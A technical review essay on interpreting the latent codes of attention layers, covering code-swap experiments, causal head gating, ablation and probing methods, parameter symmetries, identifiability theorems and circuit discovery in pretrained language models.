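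One can test what a code does by taking it from one input and inserting it into another. Suppose a trained network receives two SRAVEN puzzles. In the recipient puzzle, the last row of the relevant feature starts with 3, 2 and the rule is addition, so the answer is 5. In the donor puzzle, the row starts with 7, 4 and the rule is subtraction, so the answer is 3. The experimenter runs the network on the donor puzzle and records the answering token's codes in one layer, then runs it on the recipient puzzle with those codes inserted in the same layer and everything else unchanged.

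| Answer to the recipient puzzle | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| 1 | The network applied the donor's rule to the recipient's numbers |
| 3 | The codes carried over the donor's answer, not its rule |
| 5 | The codes in this layer don't determine the rule |
| Any other number | The swap disrupted the computation |

Only an answer of 1 that occurs consistently across many pairs of puzzles supports the fourth claim. In the opening example, the codes merely reflect an operation that an earlier layer has already carried out, so the answer would remain 5.

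The test needs at least two controls. Swapping in codes from a donor with the same rule but different numbers should leave the answer at 5. If it doesn't, the codes contain more than the rule, or the swap itself does damage. Swapping in a random code of the same length shows how often damage alone leads to a 1, which would happen about one time in eight if the network guessed. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses similar controls when swapping head outputs: donors with the same rule but entirely different tokens, and random heads from outside the circuit under study.

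The effect of an intervention also depends on which codes are replaced. Schug and colleagues analysed only the code of the last token paired with itself. If the network does the arithmetic while reading the other panels, replacing this one code may have little effect. In softmax attention, replacing it alone would also mean that each head's weights no longer sum to one. Replacing all the answering token's codes at once avoids both problems, as long as the two puzzles have their features in the same order. Otherwise the donor's scores would be applied to the wrong numbers.

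Replacing all the codes changes both which tokens contribute to the layer's output and what the layer does with them. In linear attention, the experimenter could rescale each donor code to the norm of the code it replaces, which would change the operation but largely preserve how much each token contributes. HYLA codes need no rescaling because their norms are already equal.

Addition and subtraction would be a bad pair of rules for swapping codes in HYLA, because their average codes are nearly the same. If the network subtracts by flipping a sign in an earlier layer, swapping the codes should change nothing, even if the code does select the operation. Constant and addition would probably be a better pair, because a last row that starts with 3, 3 fits both rules, and the answer is 3 under constant and 6 under addition.

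Schug and colleagues report no such swap, and no published study seems to have done one with the latent codes of an attention layer. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) comes closest. In a model that processes images and text, it recomputes a head's scores for the image tokens using the keys from a different prompt, while keeping the head's scores for text tokens, the values and all the other heads the same. It tests each of the model's 1,152 heads this way and then changes the most effective ones together. Like a code swap, this edits the scores themselves. But it selects individual heads from the whole model, so it typically changes only some of the numbers in a layer's codes, and it mainly tests which tokens the heads attend to.

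*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* looks for low-dimensional token features that provably cause a head's attention pattern. Such methods could explain how a network sets its codes, but not what the codes then do.

### Turning heads down or off

Other studies weaken or remove heads in trained networks instead of replacing their scores. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. In the notation used here, gating head h changes the layer's output to

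output(q) = Σ_k ( Σ_h G(h) a(h,q,k) W_out(h) W_value(h) ) x(k)

G(h) multiplies the score directly, so the gate shrinks the same entry in every latent code of the layer, for all tokens and inputs.

The method adjusts only the gates, not the network's weights, so that the network predicts the correct text as well as possible. It does this twice, once with a slight pressure to open the gates and once with a slight pressure to close them. A head helps with the task if its gate stays open under pressure to close, and interferes if its gate stays closed under pressure to open. If the gate follows the pressure in both runs, the head is irrelevant.

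Nam and colleagues applied this to four Llama 3 language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For syntax and commonsense questions, about a quarter of the heads helped and more than 60% were irrelevant. For mathematics, 53% helped. However, the results varied between runs. 84% of the heads helped or interfered in at least one of ten runs, but on syntax no more than 1.5% of any model's heads helped in every run. The models apparently contain several sets of heads that can perform a task, and a head's role depends on which others are active. This fits the idea that a single number in a code has no fixed meaning, but it also means a network may carry out the same task in many ways.

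A contrastive version of the method comes closer to subtasks. It searches for gates that disable one version of a task and preserve another. Nam and colleagues used six word tasks, such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital. In one version of each task, the model had to infer the task from ten examples, while in the other it received a written instruction and one example. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth.

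Gates that disabled learning from examples on the five tasks reduced accuracy with examples on the sixth task to zero. Accuracy with instructions stayed mostly intact for three of the six tasks. When the gates were meant to disable instructions instead, accuracy with examples stayed mostly intact for four. For turning singular words into plurals, these gates reduced accuracy with instructions from 98% to 0%, but accuracy with examples only from 98% to 92%. On the same task, gates meant to disable examples reduced accuracy with examples to 0%, but also reduced accuracy with instructions to 21%.

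This is causal evidence that the heads needed to infer a task from examples differ at least partly from those needed to follow an instruction, and the result also holds for a task not used to fit the gates. But the gates are the same for every input, so they can show that a subtask depends on certain heads, but not that the pattern of scores across those heads selects the subtask. A head that only supplies information to the rest of the network would also look essential.

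*Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (Nam, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) considers every combination of removed units instead of looking for one good set. It studies a small feed-forward network that answers questions about animals. The network has 36 tasks, each covering one class of features, and represents the current task in a layer of 24 units. A mask specifies which of these units are set to zero, so there are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, possible masks. Each mask gets a weight proportional to p / (1 − p), where p is the network's score with that mask. A mask with a score of 0.95 therefore gets 19 times the weight of one with a score of 0.5. For each task, the weights form a probability distribution over masks, which shows which units the network needs for that task.

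A unit is important if nearly all the probability goes to masks that keep it, and irrelevant if masks with and without it are about equally probable. A unit's importance was correlated with its activity (r = 0.66), but many highly active units were unimportant. The units also have to be considered together, because knowing whether a single unit was on reduced the uncertainty about the task by only about 4%, whereas knowing the whole mask reduced it by 83%.

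The network has no attention layers, but the method would be easy to apply to latent codes. A layer with eight heads has only 256 masks, and a layer with 16 heads has 65,536, so researchers could test every mask for each rule. The results are also a reason for caution about plots of average codes, because a rule's largest scores may belong to heads that have no effect on it.

An experimenter can also remove only the information that a probe detects. Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced this method, called amnesic probing, in 2021. The experimenter trains linear probes for a property, removes the directions those probes use in the network's internal representation, and checks whether the network's behaviour changes. If the behaviour doesn't change, it probably did not depend on the information in that form.

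In the two-head layer with linear attention, a probe for addition uses only the second score. Removing the probe's direction turns both (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (1, 0), so the layer copies the first feature and can no longer add or subtract. Removing it would change nothing if the second head had no effect on the answer.

The method is limited because latent codes have few dimensions. Removing all linear information about SRAVEN's eight rules can take up to seven of a code's 16 dimensions, and the layer might fail just because it has lost nearly half of its code. Removing seven random directions would be a necessary control. The fuzzy logic task has 16 terms and only eight heads, so removing all linear information about the terms might leave nothing of the code.

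### Swapping what attention layers write

Researchers swap attention outputs much more often than they edit scores. Gibson and colleagues' swaps in their Markov-chain networks are a clear positive case. The feed-forward layer after the second attention layer combines the attention output with the current state, which it receives separately. After a swap, the network therefore applies the donor's chain to the recipient's current state.

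Suppose state 2 follows state 1 90% of the time in chain A and 20% of the time in chain B. If a sequence from chain A ends in state 1, the network should predict state 2 with a probability of about 90%. Once it receives the attention output from a chain B sequence, that probability should be 20%. This second prediction corresponds to the answer 1 in the SRAVEN example.

Swapping the scores in these networks would probably have very little effect, because the second attention layer's scores are similar for all chains. An attention layer can therefore write an internal state that selects the task, even if the network's latent codes do not select it.

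In larger models, even swapping head outputs can fail. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) searched three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for heads that met three conditions: switching them off harmed a particular kind of task, a probe could read the task from their output, and restoring that output repaired the damage. Quirke then tested whether the output of these heads could transfer an operation to another prompt.

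Switching off the five selected heads in the Qwen model reduced the probability of the correct answer to about 15% of its previous value in calculations with clock times, and to no less than about 62% in other kinds of tasks. Restoring the output of the leading head while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then moved this head's output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, which carried over general context rather than the operation. The move raised the probability of the addition prompt's answer by a factor of about 3.4, but using the head's output from another prompt that also asked for subtraction raised the same probability by a factor of about 3.8.

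None of the heads that Quirke tested passed all the tests. He ran the full set of controls on only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task type, and he doesn't take the failures as proof that the models lack a transferable state. One reason for caution is that a known function vector raised the success rate on comparison tasks from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt specified the opposite comparison. A code swap in SRAVEN would resemble the second case, because the recipient's panels still show the original rule. If the answer stays at 5, other parts of the network might therefore have overridden the new code.

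Quirke also trained two-layer transformers with four heads to add and subtract modulo 10, a task close to two of SRAVEN's rules. A cue in the input indicated which operation to use. All three training runs reached perfect accuracy. In one of the networks, swapping the hidden state at the cue transferred the operation 97% of the time. The other two did not develop a strong state of this kind at the cue. Latent codes could also differ between training runs, so a test of the code swap should include networks from several runs.

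## Mathematical reasons why codes and subtasks can fail to match

Differences between training runs like those in Quirke's small networks can arise even when training goes well. The algebra of an attention layer leaves parts of the latent code undetermined, and the correct outputs only weakly constrain how a network divides up a task.

### Different codes can select the same operation

Suppose a layer has two heads with the same head matrix M. The operation for a code (a₁, a₂) is then

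a₁M + a₂M = (a₁ + a₂)M

so only the sum of the two scores matters. The codes (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8) all select M. But if the codes from many inputs gather around these three points, a plot will show three clusters, and the cosine similarity between the two outer ones is only 0.47.

The clusters may line up with a puzzle's three rules because the vectors from which the layer computes its scores contain a trace of the rule. A probe that subtracts the second score from the first gets about 0.6, 0 or −0.6 and identifies the rule every time. But the layer does the same thing under all three rules, because the scores affect the rest of the network only through the layer's output, which here depends on their sum and not on their difference. Later layers may use the rule, but they have to get it from the hidden state. Switching off single heads wouldn't reveal that the difference has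 no effect, because both heads contribute to the output.

Two heads in a trained network will rarely have exactly equal matrices. In general, two codes select the same operation only if the sum of the head matrices, weighted by the differences between the codes, is zero. With eight large matrices, this sum will rarely be exactly zero, but it can come close, particularly if a network has more heads than it needs. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that one can split any head into two without changing the function, by giving both the original queries and keys and dividing the head matrix between them. If training produced two such half-heads and their scores later drifted apart while the sum of the scores stayed the same, the codes would spread out as in the example.

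Two heads can also have different matrices but always write the same output. Suppose the first row is (1, 0) in one head's matrix and (1, 1) in the other's, and all other entries are zero. If feature 2 is zero in every key token that occurs, the two heads' outputs are always identical.

The remedy is to compare operations instead of codes. The distance formula given earlier for clustering does this using a table G with one entry per pair of heads. To account for features that never occur, one can define G(g,h) by taking the dot product of what heads g and h would write for the same key token, then averaging over real key tokens. The formula then gives the average squared difference between what the layer writes under two codes.

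One can also build this into the codes themselves by multiplying each code by a matrix B for which BᵀB = G. Euclidean distances between the new codes then match the distances between the operations, and k-means, t-SNE and probes can run on them as before. With two equal heads, the three codes become the same number, so the probe can no longer distinguish them.

If the heads are only nearly equal, the difference shrinks but doesn't vanish, and a probe with very large weights could still detect it. A penalty on large weights makes this less likely. Exchanging the codes and measuring the change in the layer's output is a more direct check.

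### One code can serve several subtasks

A code selects an operation, but the result also depends on what the key token contains and on what later layers do with the output. Suppose the answer to a fuzzy logic problem is x₄ when the relevant term contains x₄, and 1 − x₄ when it contains NOT x₄. These are different subtasks, but an attention layer could copy x₄ with the same code in both, and a later feed-forward layer could subtract it from 1 in the second.

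A subtask can also arise from the sum over key tokens. Suppose a linear attention layer has to continue the row 2, 5 under addition. It can apply the code for copying to both panels, and the sum over keys gives 7. For the row 5, 5 under the constant rule, it can ignore the first panel and copy only the second. The second panel has the same code in both cases, so that code alone cannot distinguish the two rules. If a rule depends on how several tokens combine, the code for a single query-key pair cannot represent it. Schug and colleagues point out that other designs could configure one operation per query token or even one for the whole sequence.

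Codes may match a subtask poorly because the attention layer computes only part of it. Once its code is fixed, a standard attention layer applies only a linear map to the key token, so any nonlinear part of the subtask has to happen when the layer sets the scores or in another layer. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) found a similar split in networks that combine separate modules with fully connected layers. When the modules were shallow, the fully connected layers computed part of the nonlinear functions that make up the task, whereas deeper modules each computed a complete function, up to a linear scaling.

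To locate the rule, one can run both the code swap described earlier and the reverse swap, which exchanges the key-token vectors and keeps the codes. If the answer follows neither the codes nor the key-token vectors, the rule probably reaches the output by a route that bypasses this layer. For rules that depend on several tokens, clustering and probing should also use the codes for all keys together.

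### The order of the heads is arbitrary, and sometimes their scale is too

Heads have no natural order. The layer adds up their outputs, so exchanging head 1 and head 2, with all their matrices, leaves the layer's output unchanged but turns every code (a₁, a₂) into (a₂, a₁). *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many changes of this kind, which alter a network's parameters but not its function. The 16 heads of a SRAVEN network have about 21 trillion possible orders, and nothing in the task favours any of them.

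Rearranging the coordinates of an attention layer preserves its output only if each head's coordinates stay together. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) tested this on a layer with two heads of four coordinates each. Of the 40,320 possible permutations of the eight coordinates, only the 1,152 that kept each head's coordinates together left the layer's output the same to within a billionth.

The weights inside a head can change in many more ways without affecting the code. Multiplying a head's value matrix by an invertible matrix and its output matrix by the inverse leaves their product, the head matrix, unchanged. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) concludes that the value and output matrices are identifiable only up to such a change. A similar change to the query and key matrices preserves every dot product, although some position encodings restrict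 it, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) notes. Scores and head matrices are therefore safer to interpret than the weights behind them. Gradients are less reliable. According to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), multiplying a head's query weights by a constant and dividing its key weights by the same constant can change how heads rank by gradient size without changing the function.

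Linear attention has an additional freedom that does change the codes. Multiply head h's query matrix by any number c except zero, and divide its value matrix by c. The new scores and the new head matrix are

a′(h,q,k) = c × a(h,q,k)

W_out(h) W′_value(h) = (1/c) × W_out(h) W_value(h)

In the operation, the two factors cancel:

a′(h,q,k) W_out(h) W′_value(h) = a(h,q,k) W_out(h) W_value(h)

The layer does exactly what it did before, for every input. Each head can have its own c, which may be negative.

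This makes cosine similarities between codes unreliable in linear attention. In the two-head layer from the beginning, the code (1, 1) selects addition and (1, −1) selects subtraction. The table shows the effect of rescaling the second head.

| c for head 2 | Code for addition | Code for subtraction | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| 0.1 | (1, 0.1) | (1, −0.1) | 0.98 |
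| 10 | (1, 10) | (1, −10) | −0.98 |

All three rows describe the same function, but someone who saw only the second might conclude that the network hardly distinguishes addition from subtraction, and someone who saw only the third might conclude that it treats them as opposites. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, makes training favour some values of the scale c over others, but these values have no particular connection to the subtasks. Flipping the signs of a head's query and value matrices doesn't change the penalty.

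In linear attention, we can sometimes even mix heads without changing the layer's operation. If we replace the scores a₁ and a₂ with a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂, and the head matrices M₁ and M₂ with (M₁ + M₂)/2 and (M₁ − M₂)/2, the output is still a₁M₁ + a₂M₂. But the code for addition changes from (1, 1) to (2, 0), and the code for subtraction from (1, −1) to (0, 2). Each subtask now has its own head, whereas the original layer used both heads for both subtasks. The mixed matrices must fit within the width of a head, which is guaranteed if each original head uses at most half its width.

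With softmax, a head's scores can't be rescaled freely. If two keys have dot products of 1 and 0, their scores are about 0.73 and 0.27. Doubling the query matrix doubles the dot products, and the scores become about 0.88 and 0.12. No constant factor turns the first pair into the second, so changing the value matrix can't compensate. Negative factors are impossible because softmax scores are always positive, and a single softmax head generally can't produce the sum of two heads' scores. The heads can still be in any order. Adding the same constant to all of a query's dot products also doesn't change the softmax scores, so codes should contain these scores rather than the dot products.

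HYLA lies in between. RMSHead gives every code the same length, so one can't rescale heads by different amounts and compensate with fixed weights. Flipping the sign of a head's scores is still possible if both its value and its output matrix change sign too. But this flips the same entry in every code, which leaves the cosine between any two codes unchanged, as does reordering the heads. The similarity between addition and subtraction that Schug and colleagues found in HYLA is therefore not an artefact of scale. The same comparison in linear attention would need a correction, such as computing the cosine between operations:

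cosine = Σ_g Σ_h a(g) G(g,h) b(h) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), where ‖a‖² = Σ_g Σ_h a(g) G(g,h) a(h)

Here a and b are the two codes, and ‖b‖ is defined like ‖a‖. Rescaling a head changes its scores and its entries in G by opposite factors, so the result stays the same. In the example, the result is 0 in all three rows if G comes from the head matrices.

These freedoms also affect comparisons between training runs. Averaging the codes of several runs head by head is meaningless, because head 3 in one run has no connection to head 3 in another. For the same reason, a probe trained on one run can't be expected to work on another. Each run needs its own probe, but one can still compare the probes' accuracies. To compare the structure of the codes, one can make a table for each run showing how similar the operations are for each pair of rules, and then compare the tables, which don't depend on the order of the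 heads.

### An impossibility theorem for unlabelled data

Even without these freedoms, a network could divide a task into different components from those the experimenter had in mind. The clearest theoretical reason for concern comes from research on disentanglement, which tries to learn representations with a separate coordinate for each underlying factor of the data, such as an object's colour or position.

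Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that separating the factors behind the data is impossible in general if the learner sees only the data. The proof assumes at least two independent factors whose joint probability density is the product of their separate densities. Infinitely many invertible transformations then make every new factor depend on every old one but leave the joint distribution unchanged.

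Two independent, normally distributed factors z₁ and z₂ with the same spread make a simple example. Define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The variables u₁ and u₂ are also independent and normally distributed with the same spread. Any set of images produced from z₁ and z₂ could equally well have come from u₁ and u₂, using an image generator that first converts them back to z₁ and z₂. A representation with one coordinate each for z₁ and z₂ mixes up u₁ and u₂, and we can't tell from the images alone which pair is correct. The theorem also covers distributions that change under rotation, such as uniform ones.

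The theorem shows that the task requires some assumptions about both the model and the data. The task may still be feasible in practice, because real data may have a structure that the right assumptions can exploit. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) repeats this qualification.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. They found no reliable way to identify the runs with high scores without labels.

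The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the networks trained on SRAVEN or fuzzy logic. Those networks learn from correct answers, not just from unlabelled observations. Their subtasks are discrete, so they have no density, and they are not independent, since the two terms of a fuzzy-logic function always differ. The claims about latent codes also require less than disentanglement. A linear probe can recover z₁ and z₂ perfectly from u₁ and u₂, even though neither z₁ nor z₂ has its own coordinate. But the theorem also allows nonlinear transformations, after which a linear probe could fail.

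### When a hypernetwork recovers its modules

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, proved a positive result. In their setting, one hypernetwork, the teacher, produces the data, and another, the student, learns to reproduce its outputs. The teacher has M modules, each of which is a matrix Θ(m). A task is a list z of M numbers, most of them zero, that mixes the modules into the first-layer weights of a small network:

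W(z) = Σ_m z(m) Θ(m)

output = Σ_i v(i) ReLU(w_i · x)

Here w_i is row i of W(z), and the output weights v(i) are the same for all tasks. The student has the same form but doesn't receive z. Its examples are grouped by task, and it fits its own code ẑ to each group.

Suppose the student reproduces the teacher perfectly on the training tasks. It will then also solve every other combination of modules under these main conditions:

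- Every module occurs in at least one training task.
- The training tasks are connected, so that one can get from any type of task to any other through types that share a module.
- The student has as many modules and hidden units as the teacher, and there are at least as many inputs as modules.
- The training inputs cover the whole input space, and the mixing weights vary continuously.

There are also technical conditions that exclude degenerate teachers, for example those with hidden units that have no effect.

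The second condition is the least obvious. With six modules, the training tasks might combine 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 5 with 6. Every module occurs, but a student may still fail to combine 1 with 6, because no task links the first three modules to the last three. Adding tasks that combine 3 with 4 solves the problem. Three randomly drawn tasks for each of the five pairs, 15 in total, are then enough for the student to handle all mixtures of the six modules, if it fits each task perfectly over the whole input space.

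A teacher with two modules and two hidden units is a simple example of what goes wrong without a link. Each unit has a single input and an output weight of 1.

| | Weight in module 1 | Weight in module 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, unit 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Teacher, unit 2 | 1 | −4 |
| Student, unit 1 | 3 | −4 |
| Student, unit 2 | 1 | −2 |

The student has swapped the two units in module 2. This makes no difference when a task uses only one module, because the network adds up its hidden units. When a task adds the two modules, the teacher's weights are 1 and −3, so an input of 1 gives an output of 1. The student's weights are −1 and −1, so the same input gives an output of 0.

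Schug and colleagues show that the size condition matters too by constructing a student with two more hidden units than its teacher. This student solves all tasks that combine modules 1 and 2 or modules 2 and 3, but fails when all three occur together. In their experiments, however, students slightly larger than the teacher recovered the modules best. With discrete tasks, recovery became noticeably worse once students had more than eight times the teacher's hidden units or more than twice its modules.

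When the conditions hold, the student recovers the modules only up to an invertible matrix F, which is the same for all tasks. The student's code is

ẑ = Fz

and each of its modules is a mixture of the teacher's modules. Its hidden units may also be in a different order, and some of their signs may be reversed. For instance, F could turn (1, 0), the code for module 1 alone, into (1, 1), and (0, 1), the code for module 2 alone, into (1, −1). Both entries of the student's code are then active whichever module the task needs. A linear probe would still identify the module without error, and it would also work on new combinations because F doesn't change. The cosine similarity between two codes may be quite different from the teacher's, however.

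They confirmed this with discrete tasks and limited data. When the training tasks covered all the modules and were connected, a linear decoder recovered the teacher's codes on new combinations with an R² close to 1. It did much worse when the tasks were disconnected.

### Why the two theorems are compatible

The recovery theorem makes the kind of assumptions that the impossibility theorem requires. It assumes that the student has the same structure as the process that generated the data, that examples are grouped by task, and that the data pair inputs with outputs rather than containing only unlabelled observations.

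The recovery is also less complete than disentanglement requires. If every entry of F is nonzero, changing one of the teacher's numbers changes every number in the student's code. Locatello and colleagues would call such a code completely entangled, even though it contains the right modules. Together, the two results suggest that it is more reasonable to expect linearly decodable subtasks than one head per subtask.

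### How far the results apply to softmax attention

In the attention paper, Schug and colleagues cite the recovery result as a possible explanation for compositional generalization in transformers. A standard attention layer mixes its head matrices by the same formula as W(z), but it doesn't meet several of the theorem's conditions.

The student in the theorem can choose any code for a task, whereas a softmax layer has to compute a separate code for each pair of tokens, with positive scores that sum to one across the keys. The proof also relies on the ReLU after the mixed weights to distinguish the hidden units. A standard attention layer has no nonlinearity there. HYLA does, but it also mixes the output weights, which the theorem keeps fixed. In a transformer, feed-forward layers and skip connections provide other ways to solve the task, so a perfect fit is little evidence about any single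 attention layer. Nobody knows how many modules a SRAVEN network should have. Its 16 heads are twice the number of rules, and more than twice the number of procedures if the network handles several rules with one procedure.

Later work covers only parts of this gap. As explained earlier, Redhardt and colleagues' theorem doesn't guarantee that a layer's codes contain the task. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) analyses networks made only of attention layers, without skip connections or layer normalization. It identifies two sources of symmetry, reordering the heads and invertible changes within each head. Even if a real softmax transformer's function determined its weights up to these symmetries, that would not show that its codes match the experimenter's subtasks, because networks with different functions can all fit the training data.

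One could test the condition on connected tasks directly in transformers by dividing SRAVEN's eight rules into two groups of four and training a network only on puzzles whose rules all come from the same group. The network would see all eight rules in 70 combinations (35 per group), but never a mixture of the groups. A second network would also train on 70 combinations, a few of which would mix the groups. If transformers behave like the hypernetworks in the theorem, the mixed combinations should noticeably improve accuracy both on new mixed puzzles and in probing for the rule. If they make no difference, the theorem probably doesn't explain why these networks generalize.

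## Evidence from pretrained language models, where subtasks are not given

Schug and colleagues analysed latent codes only in networks they trained on artificial tasks, which leaves open whether large pretrained models develop codes with a similar structure.

Schug and colleagues also trained language models, each with 50 million parameters, on 130 billion tokens of C4, a collection of web text. HYLA predicted the text better than linear attention and nearly as well as softmax attention. They take this as a hint that the hypernetwork mechanism matters in large transformers. This evidence is weak because HYLA also does more nonlinear processing for each pair of tokens. The experiment compares only performance, so it does not test whether codes match subtasks in language.

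Other researchers have since grouped attention patterns, prompts, heads and whole tasks in pretrained models. These groupings don't use latent codes, but nobody has a list of the right subtasks to check them against, and any study of codes in such models would have the same problem.

### Reading codes off a pretrained model

Latent codes are easy to extract from a pretrained model, but there are very many of them. The language model Mistral-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so each code has 32 numbers. A text of 2,048 tokens contains about 2.1 million pairs of a token with itself or an earlier one, and every layer has a code for each pair. In SRAVEN, the last token was an obvious place to look because the network gives its answer there. Ordinary text has no such place, since the model predicts the next token at every position.

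Most of these codes may also have little to do with any subtask. In softmax attention, a head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. Often the weight goes to an attention sink, a token that attracts a lot of attention whatever the query. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measured where attention goes in all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, using passages from four novels. Apart from the sink, it describes the first few dozen tokens of a document as "anchors", whose content is irrelevant to the query but which keep the softmax's denominator in its usual range. If one clustered all the codes of such a model, the clearest groups might just separate sinks and anchors from everything else.

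The same census found that nearly half the heads mainly attend to distant content and most of the others attend to nearby tokens. A third of the heads account for half of the attention that doesn't go to the sink. These figures are totals for each head over 102,400 queries, so they don't show which heads attend to the same token at the same time, which is what a latent code records.

*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one can often reconstruct a head's query, key and value vectors from those of a few other heads. Different codes might therefore also select the same operation. The result doesn't prove this, because heads that read the same information can write it in different ways, but it is a good reason to compare operations as well as codes.

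### Attention patterns in models that write code

In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) clustered attention scores from StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models. They gave 256-token pieces of Java files to the versions with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. For each head and input, the scores of all token pairs form a 256 × 256 grid, which they treated as a picture. They trained an image model to fill in hidden parts of these pictures, then used it to summarize each picture in 512 numbers.

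Their inputs covered 11 tasks, such as filling in a missing variable name, number, operator or closing bracket. With 10,000 inputs per task and one picture per head for each input, they had about 79 million pictures from the smallest model and 211 million from the largest.

The usual procedure is to reduce all the summaries to a few dimensions with UMAP and then cluster them with HDBSCAN. This requires comparing pictures across the whole dataset, which was too large for that, so Katzy and colleagues ran both steps separately for each head, on about 110,000 pictures at a time. As a result, the clusters of one head have no connection to those of another.

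If one stacks the pictures from all the heads of a layer, a latent code is the column of scores at a single pixel. Clustering each head's pictures separately can show that a head behaves differently on different inputs, but it can't reveal a recurring combination of scores across heads.

Katzy and colleagues recognized some familiar patterns among the clusters, including diagonal bands and vertical lines where many tokens attend to the same token. They also found square structures that, to their knowledge, nobody had described before. As a check, one of the 11 tasks consisted of tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. This noise produced few clear structures and no squares, although one picture closely resembled a diagonal pattern from real code.

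They suggest that the squares may indicate meaningful computation. However, random tokens also lack the repeated lines and brackets of a Java file, so the squares may just reflect repetition in the input. Shuffling the lines of real code would be a stricter control, because it would keep the repeated tokens but destroy the program's logic.

Two similar square patterns ended up in different clusters. Katzy and colleagues attribute this to their image model, which summarizes a picture as a whole and doesn't break it into smaller motifs. If the two patterns came from different heads, clustering each head separately would have kept them apart anyway. Either way, the number of clusters doesn't reliably indicate the number of things the heads do.

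They combined the heads in one experiment. For each input, they listed the cluster that each head's picture belonged to, which gave between 720 and 1,920 entries depending on the model. A classifier used this list to predict whether the model's completion was correct. Its accuracy was 55% to 70%, depending on the task, compared with 50% for guessing. Like a latent code, the list has one entry per head, but each entry describes a whole pattern, and the list covers every layer. Predicting which task an input belongs to would have been closer to the question of subtasks.

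They also switched off the heads that mattered most to the classifier. On 2,000 line-ending predictions, half of them originally wrong, this gave a net gain of up to 271 correct answers. When they switched off too many of these heads, often a few hundred, the model lost all its correct answers. The heads affect the output, but this intervention, like causal head gating, can't test what a particular code selects.

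### Grouping prompts by the connections they use

One can also group inputs by how much each part of a model contributes to its answer. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) uses this idea to question a common way of finding a circuit, a small set of connections between heads and feed-forward layers that is enough to perform a task. Researchers average each connection's importance over many examples of the task and keep the most important connections. This always produces a single circuit, even if the model handles some examples differently from others.

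Faithfulness measures how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. Let m be the average amount by which the score of the correct answer exceeds that of a particular wrong answer. To test a circuit, the experimenter replaces the values on all other connections with values from a prompt that calls for the wrong answer. Faithfulness is then

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

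where "nothing" means that the experimenter has replaced every connection. If m is 4 for the full model, −1 for nothing and 3.6 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 4.6 / 5 = 0.92. A circuit that works as well as the full model scores 1. Scores can exceed 1 if the circuit does better than the model, and they are negative if it does worse than nothing.

Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed two tasks. In one, the model adds two numbers. In the other, called entity binding, it reads that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, then must say what box D contains. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with circuits made of the top 5% of connections.

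| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The separate circuits for addition and entity binding each fail on the other task, so the model apparently handles the two tasks differently. The circuit found on the mixture does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. It is mostly a union of the two separate circuits. Of its connections, 28% are in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. A researcher who treated the mixture as one task would have seen high faithfulness and no sign of a problem.

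A probe on latent codes could have high accuracy even if its label doesn't correspond to any one operation. If a model has two ways of retrieving a fact and the experimenter labels both "retrieval", the probe may find a boundary that puts both groups of codes on the correct side.

To test whether this happens within ordinary tasks, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. The variants differed in wording, complexity or the kind of objects involved. For 136 pairs of variants across three models, they checked whether each variant's circuit also worked on the other, after allowing for noise. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither direction for 7.

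These totals mostly describe entity binding, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. For sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated sequence, all nine pairs transferred both ways. One-way transfer is also ambiguous, because one circuit may contain the other or the two may only partly overlap. But some of the differences are large, even between cases that most people would call the same subtask. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position and 0.27 on the eighth.

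Rai and colleagues grouped the examples before looking for circuits. For each example, they estimated how much each connection contributed to the answer and kept the connections that made up 99% of the total. They reduced these lists to 20 dimensions with principal component analysis and clustered them with k-means, without task labels.

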